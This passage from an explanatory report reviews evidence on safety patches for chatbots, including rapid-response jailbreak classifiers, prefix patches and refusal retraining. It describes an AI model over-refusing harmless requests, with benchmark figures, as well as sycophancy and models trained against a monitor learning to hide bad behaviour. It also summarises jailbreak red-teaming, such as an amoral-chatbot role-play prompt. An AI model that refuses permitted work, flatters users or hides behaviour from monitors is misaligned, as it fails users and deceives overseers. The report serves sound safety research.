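| Sharma and colleagues, improved method, several kinds of weapon | Claude traffic | 1.74% | 17,400 |
| Sharma and colleagues, chemical weapons only | Claude traffic | 0.38 points added | 3,800 |
| Same | WildChat chemistry conversations | 3.4 points added | 34,000 |
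| Same | Easier chemistry exam questions | 1.50% | 15,000 |
| Same | Graduate-level chemistry questions | 26.05% | 260,500 |
| Cunningham and colleagues, final system | Claude traffic | 0.05% | 500 |

### Small percentages at scale

Suppose a chatbot receives 1 million harmless requests a day and a patch raises its false positive rate by 0.5 percentage points. The patch blocks 1,000,000 × 0.005 = 5,000 more harmless requests every day. If the developer ships the patch before reviewing it and the review takes 14 days, the patch will have blocked 70,000 more harmless requests by the end of the review.

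Harmful requests are usually much rarer. Suppose people try the housekeeping manual 200 times a day, and the patch lowers its success rate from 50% to 5%. The patch then prevents 90 harmful answers a day and blocks about 56 harmless requests for each one. That could be an excellent trade if the harmful answers would help someone build a chemical weapon, but it looks much worse if they contain household chemistry that anyone can find in a library.

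An average over all traffic can also hide a high refusal rate for a small group of users. If 10,000 of the million requests are graduate-level chemistry questions and the classifier blocks 26.05% of them, the developer would see only a small rise in overall refusals, because the 2,605 blocked questions are 0.26% of all requests.

### Attackers who keep trying

Peng and colleagues tested altered attacks, but they chose the alterations themselves, and nobody studied the new defence to find its weaknesses. The researchers noted that attackers who knew how a rapid-response system worked might design attacks to exploit it.

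In later tests at Anthropic, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack the prototype, explained how it was built, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that would get detailed answers to ten dangerous questions. They estimated that 183 active participants spent about 4,720 hours on it (plausible range 3,242 to 7,417). None of the 113 reports described a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. Many of the highest-scoring attackers exploited the automatic grading, so they probably learned less than their scores suggest.

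The design did less well in later testing. Cunningham and colleagues counted "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning attacks that obtained sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. Testers found 13 in 695,000 attempts on a system of the older design, and four of those attacks worked on all eight questions. This system differed from the prototype and refused far fewer harmless requests. Still, the earlier failure to find a universal jailbreak didn't mean that the approach was secure.

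Anthropic responded by redesigning the classifiers. In the final system, a linear probe, which is a detector that uses very little compute, checks the main model's internal calculations for signs of harmful content. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, which evaluates the question and answer together, and the system combines the two scores. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on this version. In about 198,000 attempts, they found one high-risk vulnerability and no attack that worked on all eight questions.

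At the older system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced between three and four such vulnerabilities. Finding only one is encouraging, but with numbers this small, luck could explain the difference. The saving in computing is clearer. The final system used 3.5% as much computing as the older design, a reduction of about 29-fold. The 40-fold saving that Cunningham and colleagues report is relative to an intermediate version that used 50% more computing than the older design.

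These tests also give a rough idea of how long a patch might last. The tester who found the one serious attack on the final system reported spending 30 hours on it. The four attacks that worked on every question against the older design took an average of 27 hours. A group of five could do 30 hours' work in a day, so a patch that takes two weeks to review might start failing soon after release. But most people who use a jailbreak copy it from someone else, and a patch could stop many of them even after an expert had found a way around it.

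None of these papers tested what happens when a developer ships a patch, attackers respond, and the developer patches again within days. Anthropic's sequence of designs comes closest, but it took about a year and involved a new kind of defence. It therefore provides little evidence on whether quickly retraining an existing classifier can keep up with determined attackers.

### Noticing the attack

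Peng and colleagues assumed that the developer could recognise harmful answers after the model had given them, but not in time to stop them. In the experiment, another language model judged whether answers were harmful, and the researchers treated its judgments as correct.

Sharma and colleagues' output classifier relaxes part of this assumption because it can stop an answer partway through. They found that 117 of 10,000 attempted attacks (1.17%) revealed harmful information before the classifier stopped the answer. The classifier could stop harmful answers because the developer had already decided that chemical weapons were dangerous and trained it on thousands of examples. It might not detect a kind of harm it hadn't been trained on.

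Testers in a bounty programme are also paid to report their successes. Someone using the housekeeping manual to hurt people wouldn't report it, and a developer can't collect even one example of an attack until somebody spots it. Peng and colleagues suggested paying people to report jailbreaks and monitoring for new ones, but their experiment starts after an attack has been spotted.

### A prefix that works as a patch

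Another quick fix adds to the model's input instead of filtering it. *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025; listed for 2026 by the machine-learning conference ICLR) proposed "safety policy patching". A language model converts a prompt into a sequence of number lists before processing it, and the patch places 50 extra lists at the front. This works a little like adding a line to the system prompt, except that training sets the numbers, which don't have to correspond to any words.

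For Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, the patch adds about 0.003% to the model's parameter count. It leaves the original weights unchanged and takes up 4.71 MB, compared with about 13 GB for the whole model, so a customer who runs the model on their own machines could easily download and remove it.

Training the patch requires a second model that already behaves more safely. In the first stage, the researchers adjust the prefix until the original model tends to reproduce the safer model's answers. In the second stage, they give it pairs of answers to the same prompt, a safe one from the safer model and an unsafe one from the original. For each pair, they try to increase

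r = [log p₊(safe) − log p(safe)] − [log p₊(unsafe) − log p(unsafe)]

where p is the probability that the original model gives to an answer and p₊ is the probability after the patch. If the patch doubles the probability of the safe answer and halves that of the unsafe one, r is log 4. The researchers found that they needed both stages. Imitation alone left the model fluent but still toxic, while the second stage alone reduced toxicity but damaged the writing.

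The researchers tested the patches on prompts that tend to produce abusive text, and counted how many prompts led to at least one toxic answer in 25 attempts. They also measured perplexity, which is how improbable the text is according to another language model. Higher perplexity usually means less fluent writing.

| Model | Prompts with a toxic answer, before | After | Perplexity, before | After | Rise in perplexity |
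|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 99.2% | 12.5% | 8.67 | 10.85 | 25% |
| Llama-3-8B | 98.3% | 45.8% | 8.04 | 14.40 | 79% |
| Aya-23-8B | 96.7% | 12.5% | 9.09 | 12.55 | 38% |

The reductions in toxicity are large, but Arif and colleagues' claim that the patches preserve fluency is hard to reconcile with the result for Llama-3-8B. Some of the increase may be harmless, since a polite continuation of an abusive prompt is less predictable than an abusive one. The researchers also report only minor changes in the two Llama models' scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

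Adding the plain instruction "Generate safe responses" did much less. With it, Llama-2-7B still gave a toxic answer to 83.1% of the prompts, and its perplexity rose to 12.90, higher than with the learned patch. These results probably understate what a system prompt edit can do in a modern chatbot, because the tested models lacked the training that teaches chatbots to follow instructions well.

Patches for different problems interfered with each other. In a separate experiment on Llama-2-7B, a toxicity patch reduced the share of prompts with a toxic answer from 100% to 43%, but slightly worsened both measures of gender bias. Averaging the toxicity patch with a gender-bias patch brought the toxic share back to 100%. Placing a new bias patch after the toxicity patch left the toxic share at 83%. The best compromise was to train one patch on toxicity and then on bias while repeating some of the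 toxicity examples, which left 58% of prompts with a toxic answer. A developer that ships a series of urgent patches would therefore have to test all of them together each time it adds one, including on the problems that earlier patches had fixed.

Arif and colleagues also trained patches to make models refuse harmful requests and tested them on 320 such requests. The patched models resisted these requests about as well as the safer models they had learned from, and did so again when automated attacks adapted to their answers. In the main results, the researchers judge these patches by attack success and perplexity. A model that politely refused every request would do well on the first measure and might do well on the second, so neither would reveal a patch that blocked harmless questions.

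This method needs a safer model for the patch to imitate, which limits its use in an emergency. If a new jailbreak works on every model the developer has, there may be no such model. As with new weights, outsiders couldn't read a learned prefix to see what it was for.

### Where the time goes

The patches themselves are quick to make. Arif and colleagues took 1.70 hours to train a prefix that reduces toxicity, compared with 2.32 hours for LoRA, a common way of training a small addition inside the model. LoRA reduced toxicity slightly more, by 73% compared with 69%, but it increased running time by 24%, compared with 2.5% for the prefix. Anthropic estimates that building a new classifier takes even less time, although its changes to Fable 5's biology classifier took weeks.

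None of these experiments measured the total time from the first use of a new jailbreak until every user has the fix. If a developer needs ten days to discover the attack and two hours to train a classifier, cutting a one-day review will save less time than better monitoring would.

Some checks are also quick enough to keep in a fast track. Suppose the old classifier blocks 0.5% of harmless requests and the new one blocks 1%. In a test of 1,000 harmless prompts, the developer would expect the old version to block 5 and the new one to block 10, a gap that could easily be due to chance. With 5,000 prompts, the developer would expect 25 and 50, a gap much less likely to be due to chance. By running both versions on the same prompts, staff could also see exactly which questions the patch had started to block. They could add a separate set of specialist chemistry questions so that the overall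 average wouldn't hide errors on those.

Sharma and colleagues recommend keeping tests for older attacks as well, because a new classifier can look better overall while becoming much weaker against one kind of jailbreak. Their own programme also found a fault in how the classifiers had been connected to the chatbot, which at first made one report look like a universal jailbreak. Running a classifier on a fixed list of prompts might miss a fault like that, so somebody has to attack the complete system, which takes longer.

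Even a very fast response comes after the model has given at least one harmful answer. Peng and colleagues warned that rapid response alone may be inadequate when a single answer could cause great harm. A developer might accept a few dangerous answers for the housekeeping manual before the patch arrives, but if a jailbreak could give someone the missing step in making a biological weapon, the developer would need to restrict access before knowing whether the patch worked.

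## Experiments on retraining the model: over-refusal, lost capability, sycophancy and new weaknesses

Refusal training can change answers unrelated to the flaw it is meant to fix. Experiments clearly show that it can cause over-refusal, but the evidence on lost capability is more mixed. The evidence on sycophancy and new weaknesses comes mostly from training that wasn't meant to make models safer.

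Most of these experiments used small, downloadable models, because outsiders can't freely retrain the weights of Claude or GPT-5. The companies that make these models have more data and staff to correct side effects, so the side effects may be smaller in their products.

### How a model learns to refuse too much

Refusal examples don't mark which words made the request harmful, so the model can learn to react to the wrong ones. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) give the example of a request for the steps to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents. The model may associate refusing with theft, but also with filing cabinets, office documents or the phrase "explain the steps". The researchers call these harmless cues refusal triggers.

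To test this explanation, they had GPT-4o remove the harmful part of each training request and keep the rest. The burglary request became a question about opening a filing cabinet legally. An "uncensored" version of Llama 3, which answered most harmful requests, refused 3.63% of these harmless questions before training. After training on harmful requests alone, it refused all of them. The researchers then reworded the questions to resemble the training data progressively less, but the model still refused 96.39% of the loosest rewordings. Giving harmless examples four times the weight of harmful ones lowered the refusal rate from 100% to 71.37% on the original questions and from 96.39% to 45.38% on the loosest rewordings.

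A developer patching a finished chatbot should expect smaller effects, since this model almost never refused requests before this training. The mechanism would be the same, though. A model trained to refuse the housekeeping manual might also start refusing harmless requests that involve household chemicals or Victorian prose, including those from worried parents and novelists.

Harmless training data reduces over-refusal most when it resembles the harmful data. Xue and colleagues compared about 22,000 general instructions with only 248 harmless requests built from the refusal triggers. The model refused 95.75% of the school mathematics problems in a standard test when trained with the general instructions, but 0.99% when trained with the matched requests. The matched requests left the model slightly easier to attack. Attacks using one set of harmful requests succeeded 7.95% of the time, compared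 with 1.36% with the general instructions and 85.71% before training. The model also still over-refused with the matched requests, rejecting 21.11% of another set of harmless requests, up from 5%.

A developer in a hurry could have a language model write matched examples, but someone would still have to check that they were harmless.

### Two tests of over-refusal

Ordinary questions rarely provoke refusals, so researchers test for over-refusal with harmless questions that look dangerous. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 of these, written by hand. Some use a word with two meanings, as in buying a can of coke, while others ask about violence in a video game or the definition of a crime. *XSTest* also includes 200 unsafe versions of these questions, because a model that answered everything would get a perfect score on the safe ones.

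The researchers read every answer and distinguished full refusals from partial ones, in which a model declines and then answers anyway. The largest Llama 2 chat model fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partially refused another 21.6%. It fully refused 24 of the 25 questions set in a safe context such as a game. Without Meta's original system prompt, the model fully refused 14% of all the safe questions and partially refused 15.6%, so the prompt caused much, but not all, of the over-refusal. Meta's researchers dropped the prompt after this and other criticism.

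Röttger and colleagues blamed lexical overfitting for over-refusal, meaning that the model reacts to particular words regardless of context. The refusal-trigger explanation is similar, but triggers can include whole situations as well as words.

*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) used language models to write its test prompts. A model with few restrictions wrote harmful requests and rewrote each one as five harmless requests that other models might still refuse. Three models then voted on whether each rewrite was harmless. The benchmark contains 80,000 prompts judged safe, including a hard subset of about 1,000, and 600 harmful prompts for comparison. The researchers estimated that if 10% of the rewrites were harmful before the vote, about 1.8% of the accepted ones would be. The hard subset contains only prompts that several leading models had refused, so a 30% refusal rate on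 it doesn't mean that a chatbot refuses 30% of ordinary questions.

*OR-Bench* found that, across 32 models, those that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more safe ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* found almost no such relationship among its 21 models. The two papers used different models and prompts, and *OR-Bench* deliberately collected borderline cases, where caution is most likely to cause mistakes.

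Successive versions of the same model give a better idea of what retraining does. Between the March 2023 and January 2024 versions of GPT-3.5, refusals on OR-Bench's hard subset fell from 57.4% to 12.7%. But the January 2024 version refused only 62% of the harmful prompts, and Cui and colleagues concluded that the improvement had made the model less safe. OpenAI could have changed many other things between versions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause, but it suggests that a fix for over-refusal needs as much checking as the patch that caused the problem.

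### Adding more safety examples

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, trained three small models on 20,000 general examples plus varying numbers of safety examples, from 100 to 2,000, most of which were refusals. Adding only 100 safety examples made harmful answers less common, and adding 500 to 1,000 made them much less common. With 2,000, one model gave overcautious answers to more than half of 50 safe questions from an early version of XSTest.

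Two later papers found the same pattern. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) reports that adding more safety examples brought diminishing safety gains and more refusals of harmless questions. In *DataRx* (2026), safer versions of three models generally refused more harmless questions.

Adding safety examples to a fixed amount of general data also raises their share of the total. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) varied that share for a small Brazilian Portuguese model. Over-refusal fell from 32.4% to 5.9% as general examples rose from 10% to 50% of the safety training data, then rose to 11.8% at 60%. Those percentages match 11, 2 and 4 refusals out of 34 prompts. The overall fall is convincing, but the final rise is only two prompts and could be chance.

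The best controlled experiment, in Gupta, Shah and Zhang's *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), closely resembles a developer's response to new jailbreaks. The researchers ran 5,000 jailbreak prompts on Llama-3-8B, a model that already had safety training, and collected 64 answers to each. They kept the 2,388 prompts that worked only some of the time. They then trained the model on the half of these that had worked most often, pairing each prompt with one of the model's own safe answers.

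A control model was trained on the same number of ordinary harmless prompts, to separate the effect of the jailbreak examples from that of further training in general. Two other models were trained on a mixture of jailbreaks and harmless lookalikes, which use role-play and other jailbreak techniques to ask for something innocent.

| Training given to Llama-3-8B | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Harmless lookalikes refused | Plain harmless prompts refused |
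|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| Plain harmless prompts (control) | 12.8% | 32.4% | 4.7% |
| Hardest jailbreaks | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| Hardest jailbreaks and harmless lookalikes | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |
| Random jailbreaks and harmless lookalikes | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% |

Training on the hardest jailbreaks alone prevented 94 successful attacks per 1,000 attempts. It also added 614 refusals per 1,000 harmless lookalikes and 275 per 1,000 plain harmless prompts. The control model refused plain prompts about as often as before, so the jailbreak examples caused most of the added refusals. Anthropic's chemical-weapons classifiers added far fewer refusals, but they were tested on a different model and different requests.

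Mixing in harmless lookalikes recovered much of the lost helpfulness and kept most of the protection against the attacks in the table, but not against a second set of jailbreaks. Those jailbreaks succeeded 3.2% of the time before training, 2.9% after the model trained on the hardest jailbreaks and lookalikes, and 4.4% after it trained on random ones. Gupta and colleagues write that results on all three of their safety tests stayed well below the original model's level, which is true of the smaller model they tested but not of this one.

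A developer who tested the mixed patch only on the first set of attacks would overestimate its protection, because it more than halved the danger there but prevented almost nothing on the second set. The patched model also refused plain harmless prompts about three times as often as before.

### Refusals by current models

Newer models do much better on the older tests. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) ran several public test sets on six commercial models in August 2026. Two other models judged each answer, which counted as a refusal only if both agreed. FalseReject is another collection of harmless prompts, and HarmBench is a collection of harmful ones.

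| Model | XSTest, safe prompts | OR-Bench, hard subset | FalseReject | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% | 94.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% | 91.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 6.2% | 15.7% | 59.7% |

Haiku 4.5 refused only 4 of the 250 safe questions in XSTest but almost a third of OR-Bench's hard subset, so a developer who checked a safety patch with XSTest alone could miss a large rise in over-refusal. Tests that still reveal problems today may also become too easy, so fast-track rules that named a particular test would need regular updating.

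The link between safety and over-refusal also appears in these figures. The six models rank in nearly the same order on HarmBench and OR-Bench's hard subset, with only Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol swapping places. Six models are too few to establish much, and the figures count only refusals the model itself wrote. Opus 5 looks permissive on HarmBench partly because Anthropic's classifier blocked another 34.6% of the prompts before the model could refuse them.

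The classifier also caused most of Opus 5's over-refusal on OR-Bench. It blocked 17.4% of the hard subset, on top of the 6.2% that the model refused. To reduce that total, Anthropic would do better to start with the classifier than to retrain the model to be less cautious.

Refusals can be far more common in a single field. *RefusalBench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 refused harmless biology prompts in 91.7% of trials and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 41.7%. The test used only 12 such prompts, with five trials each, so the results are weak evidence about biology questions in general. A refusal rate alone also doesn't distinguish refusals by the model from refusals by a classifier.

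### Answering the safe part of a request

The wording of the training answers, as well as the choice of prompts, affects how often a model refuses harmless requests. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compares three kinds of safety answer: a statement of refusal, an explanation of why the request is a problem, and both together. Models trained on explanations alone refused fewer harmless requests than the others, with either 256 or 2,048 examples.

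OpenAI has stopped treating every request as something to either answer fully or refuse. Its researchers found that an earlier model, o3, refused a request about igniting a firework material from a distance but gave the same information when asked in more technical language. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes a method that judges the model's answer instead of guessing the user's intent.

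The model first learns to choose between a full answer, a general answer that leaves out dangerous details, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. It then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it tries out answers and receives a score for each. The score is

r = h × s

where h is how helpful the answer is and s is how well it follows OpenAI's safety policy, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

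Some invented scores show how this would work for the housekeeping manual. Full instructions for making toxic gas might have h = 1 and s = 0, for a score of 0. A bare refusal might have h = 0.2 and s = 1, for a score of 0.2. A warning about which products never to mix, without quantities or instructions, might have h = 0.8 and s = 1, for a score of 0.8. Training would then push the model toward the warning, which is the answer a worried parent needs.

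Yuan and colleagues tested the method by comparing two versions of a model similar to o4-mini. The versions had the same design, amount of safety training and other training, and differed only in their approach to safety. They used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT and generated four answers to each. On requests that could have good or bad uses, the new version gave safer answers than the one trained to refuse, and it was about equally safe on openly malicious requests. The method also made answers more helpful and the remaining safety failures less severe. OpenAI used it in GPT-5.

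This is the strongest evidence that developers can avoid at least part of the trade-off. However, OpenAI was studying its own method. It also relaxed its policy on wrongdoing at the same time, so that models could give general information about crimes, and some of the added helpfulness may come from that change.

The method is also poorly suited to emergencies because it needs a written policy for each kind of harm, models that can score both safety and helpfulness, and a round of reinforcement learning. A developer responding to a new jailbreak over a weekend could much more easily collect a few hundred refusals.

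### Lost capability

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before giving its answer. Refusal training can interfere with this if the examples teach the model to think very briefly. Researchers call the resulting loss of ability a safety tax. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it through the change

Δ = J(θ) − J(θ₀)

where θ₀ is the model's weights before safety training, θ is its weights afterward, and J is its performance on reasoning tasks. If Δ is negative, the model has paid a tax of that size.

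In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured lost capability in s1.1-32B, a freely downloadable reasoning model. They trained it on 1,000 harmful questions with safe answers, making five passes through the data. In one dataset, DirectRefusal, every answer was a short, fixed piece of reasoning followed by a refusal. In the other, SafeChain, the answers included long reasoning.

| Version of the model | Harmful answers | Competition mathematics (AIME) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) | General mathematics (MATH500) | Average of the three tests |
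|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 60.4% | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% |
| After DirectRefusal | 0.8% | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% |
| After SafeChain | 30.8% | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers but lowered the model's average score on these tests by 30.9 points. That left it below the ordinary model from which its developers had built it, which averaged 40.8%. SafeChain lowered the score by only 7.1 points, but the model still gave harmful answers to almost a third of the harmful questions.

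The DirectRefusal training took ten minutes on eight powerful processors. A developer could therefore produce a patch that badly damages the model very quickly, but could also detect the damage quickly, because on 100 general mathematics problems the original model would get about 92 right and the patched one about 49. With so few problems, the developer could easily miss the 4-point loss on the same test after SafeChain training.

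The main comparisons don't show whether safety training itself caused the loss. The researchers trained the model only on harmful questions, without mathematics or science to maintain its other abilities. They also didn't compare it with a model trained on harmless questions and equally short answers. Some of the damage from DirectRefusal may therefore have come from teaching the model to stop reasoning, whatever the subject.

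Their other results show how much the effect varies. DeepSeek32B lost only about 1 point on GPQA after training on SafeChain, but its harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. The researchers suggest that it lost so little because a related DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain answers, so their style was familiar. After the same training, LIMO32B lost about 8 points on GPQA, and its harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

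SafeChain's developers had reported that their data could improve reasoning on some tests, but Huang and colleagues didn't reproduce that result. Bianchi and colleagues provide a clearer counterexample. After they added 2,000 safety examples, their main model's score went from 77.16% to 77.09% on a reading comprehension test and from 79.65% to 79.33% on a test of everyday physical reasoning. These tests are much easier than competition mathematics, though, and the models weren't built to reason at length. The 20,000 general examples in the same training run probably also helped keep the scores steady.

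Later researchers have tried to reduce the safety tax in reasoning models. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes several approaches, such as selecting better safety reasoning examples and freezing the weights that matter most for reasoning. It also cites a study in which shorter reasoning gave a better balance between safety and ability, so short examples aren't always harmful. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), earlier methods had reduced the tax, but a slight loss remained.

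A slight loss may be acceptable if the patch stops a dangerous jailbreak. But the developer needs to know how large the loss is, and the average score from one model and one dataset is a poor guide to results on other models or datasets.

### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is agreeing with users at the expense of the truth. Training can encourage it without teaching the model any false facts, because a model that learns to support people's feelings may also start to support their beliefs. For example, if someone upset about a filthy kitchen says that bleach and ammonia clean better together, a sycophantic chatbot might comfort them and agree, even though the mixture releases toxic gas.

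*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) tested the effect of training models on answers rewritten in a friendlier tone. The rewriting instructions asked for empathy, caring language, reassurance and validation of the user's feelings, and required all factual details and technical accuracy to stay unchanged. The training still made the models less reliable and more sycophantic.

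A developer might release a patch that makes a chatbot gentler with people in distress and reasonably call it a safety improvement. Tests of tone alone would miss the damage if the chatbot also stopped correcting distressed people who were wrong about something important, so the developer would have to test for that too.

But the experiment changed the models' warmth, so it doesn't show that a safety-motivated change causes sycophancy. The refusal-training experiments by Bianchi, Huang, Gupta and their colleagues don't show this either, because they measured harmful answers, refusals and general ability, but not sycophancy. Nor does the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025, because it was not a safety patch.

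A patch against sycophancy could also overcorrect. If its training examples mostly show the model correcting users' mistakes, the model might learn to contradict anyone who expresses an opinion. This would resemble over-refusal, except that a user's ordinary confidence would trigger it.

A test of a patch for sycophancy would need to include users who are right as well as users who are wrong. Suppose a patch reduces the number of wrong claims a chatbot agrees with from 40 in 100 to 10, but also reduces the number of correct claims it agrees with from 95 in 100 to 70. A test with only wrong claims would show 30 fewer errors but miss the 25 new ones, which might include failing to agree with a parent who was right that two cleaning products were dangerous.

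### New weaknesses

Retraining can make a model easier to misuse even when the training data is harmless. This happened in the controls that Gupta and colleagues trained on ordinary harmless prompts. On a test of plainly harmful requests, Llama-3-8B gave harmful answers 1.1% of the time before this training, 6.8% after it, and 8.1% after twice as much. In the smaller model, the rate rose from 8.0% to 10.6% and then to 16.6%.

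The smaller model did become more resistant to jailbreaks, whose success rate fell from 20.1% to 11.8% after the shorter training. And when the researchers included jailbreaks with safe answers in the training, both models gave harmful answers to fewer than 2% of the plainly harmful requests. Still, a developer that responds to complaints about over-refusal by quickly training a chatbot on harmless questions could weaken its refusals of harmful ones, and a test for over-refusal wouldn't detect this.

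Adding more safety data can also make a model less safe. In *DataRx*, a small number of examples from one safety dataset greatly reduced the attack success rate, but adding more sometimes raised it again. The paper tentatively attributes this to the model learning the particular dangers in the examples too narrowly. Bianchi and colleagues found that models that learned to refuse harmful questions, such as how to break into a house, were more likely to obey harmful instructions than models trained on instructions.

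Training a model on a narrow task can also make it behave badly on a broad but uneven range of other questions. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) studies this phenomenon. The experiments that drew attention to emergent misalignment in 2025 used harmful data, so they don't show that refusal training would have the same effect. They do show that a developer can't assume a narrow set of examples will produce a narrow change.

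To find the reason, Zhang and colleagues compared the models' internal calculations before and after training. Training had shifted these calculations in similar ways on the training prompts and on the questions used to test for bad behaviour, so its effects had apparently spread beyond the narrow task. The researchers also tried different training schedules, but found no strong case in which a model learned the narrow task equally well and behaved better elsewhere.

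They also found that the models' internal calculations before training partly predicted how well the models would behave on particular questions afterward. If the same were true of refusal training, a developer short of time could use such predictions to decide which answers to check first. That would still require experiments on safety data, and the developer would have to keep some unrelated questions in the test in case the predictions were wrong.

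People can also trigger a safety system's false positives to deny service to others. Training a model against a monitor, a system that checks for bad behaviour, can teach the model to hide that behaviour rather than stop it. A review after release would then be less likely to find the problem.

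## Watching deployed models before and after an update

The experiments on retraining mostly used small models, and the researchers wrote the patches themselves. Outsiders can study an update to a commercial chatbot by asking it the same questions before and after the update and comparing the answers, which doesn't require the weights or the developer's help. For the housekeeping manual jailbreak, they might send 100 versions of the jailbreak and 100 ordinary questions about cleaning products, then send all 200 again after the patch.

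The hard part is getting answers from the old version. Developers usually replace it, so testers must have questioned it before they knew an update was coming. They also need to know how much the answers vary by chance, because a chatbot can give different answers to the same question.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI offered dated copies of both models through its API, the interface other companies' software uses, so the researchers could still query the older versions. They kept the default system prompt and chose a setting that makes answers less random.

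One test also measured the remaining randomness by asking each version of GPT-3.5 the same opinion survey questions twice. The March version gave a different answer the second time on 2.8% of the questions, and the June version on 7.0%. Between the two versions, answers differed on 27%, far more than this randomness would explain.

| Test given to GPT-4 | Questions | March | June |
|---|---|---|---|
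| Sensitive questions answered | 100 | 21% | 5% |
| The same questions answered when asked with a jailbreak | 100 | 78% | 31% |
| Opinion survey questions answered | 1,506 | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Numbers correctly identified as prime or composite | 1,000 | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Programs that worked exactly as written | 50 | 52% | 10% |
| Programs that worked once the researchers removed any extra text | 50 | 52% | 70% |
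| Medical licensing questions answered correctly | 340 | 86.6% | 82.1% |

The sensitive questions were ones a chatbot isn't supposed to answer directly, such as a request for ways to make money illegally. The researchers labelled every response by hand. In June, GPT-4 stopped answering 16 of the 100 questions and didn't start answering any others. The jailbreak, which asked the model to play an amoral chatbot in a story, also worked much less often on GPT-4 in June. Chen and colleagues thought OpenAI had probably added a stronger safety layer. If so, the June update included something like a safety patch, which made a publicly shared jailbreak less effective without stopping it. GPT-3.5 answered 8 of the sensitive questions in June, up from 2, and the jailbreak still worked on it 96% of the time.

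This test couldn't detect over-refusal because it had no harmless questions that looked dangerous. The opinion survey gives a hint of it. When asked whether the United States would be more or less important in 30 years, the March version of GPT-4 picked an answer, while the June version replied that it had no personal opinions. OpenAI may have wanted that. Someone using GPT-4 to study political bias would have lost most of their data, but a company worried about a chatbot taking political positions might have welcomed the change.

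GPT-4 also explained its refusals less. Its average response to the sensitive questions shrank from 652 characters to 141, partly because it now gave a one-line apology instead of a paragraph of reasons. If it mistakenly refused a parent's question about bleach, the parent would have had less idea how to rephrase it.

### Changed behaviour or lost ability

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, argued that the paper's results showed a change in behaviour and no loss of capability, though many readers had taken them as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse. A model can still have an ability that it no longer shows in response to a particular prompt. Developers regularly retrain a model's behaviour, but they rarely repeat the long and expensive training that gives the model its abilities.

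The first version of the paper tested the models only on prime numbers, so a model could score 100% by always answering "prime" and zero by always answering "composite". Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime", while the June version almost always guessed "composite". They judged both versions equally bad at the task. The March version would list the divisors it needed to check, then give an answer without checking them.

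The table uses results from a revision of the paper, in which Chen and colleagues added 500 composite numbers. These figures support the criticism of the June version, which identified 499 of the 500 composites but only 12 of the 500 primes. The March version did better than guessing, identifying 488 primes and 352 composites. But Chen and colleagues included easy composites such as 16,450, which the March version rejected for being even, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with factors below 30. The March version probably spotted the easy composites and guessed at the rest.

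Much of the drop came from GPT-4 ignoring the researchers' instruction to think step by step. Its average response on this test fell from 638 characters to 4, the length of "[No]". When the researchers asked for only a yes or no, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%. The gap was about 9 points, compared with 33 when they asked for step-by-step reasoning.

The programming result is an even clearer case of a misleading measurement. GPT-4's score for usable code fell by four-fifths, although the model had apparently become better at these problems. The June version had begun to put formatting marks around its code, which help a website display the code but stop it from running. With the marks removed, the June version wrote 35 correct programs out of 50, up from 26 for the earlier version.

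But a company whose software ran GPT-4's code automatically would have had a broken product. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this part of the finding. People work hard to find prompts that suit their purposes, and an update can break those prompts even if the model could still do the job with different ones. A developer testing a safety patch should therefore check the format of the answers as well as their content.

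The comparison doesn't show that stricter refusals caused any of the other changes. OpenAI could have altered many things in three months, and some results improved. When GPT-4 was used in a program that looks up facts in several steps, its score rose from 1.2% to 37.8%. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Zou himself said it was very difficult to say whether either model was getting better or worse in general. The software developer Willison (2023) doubted that GPT-4 had declined, but complained that "the lack of release notes and transparency may be the biggest story here".

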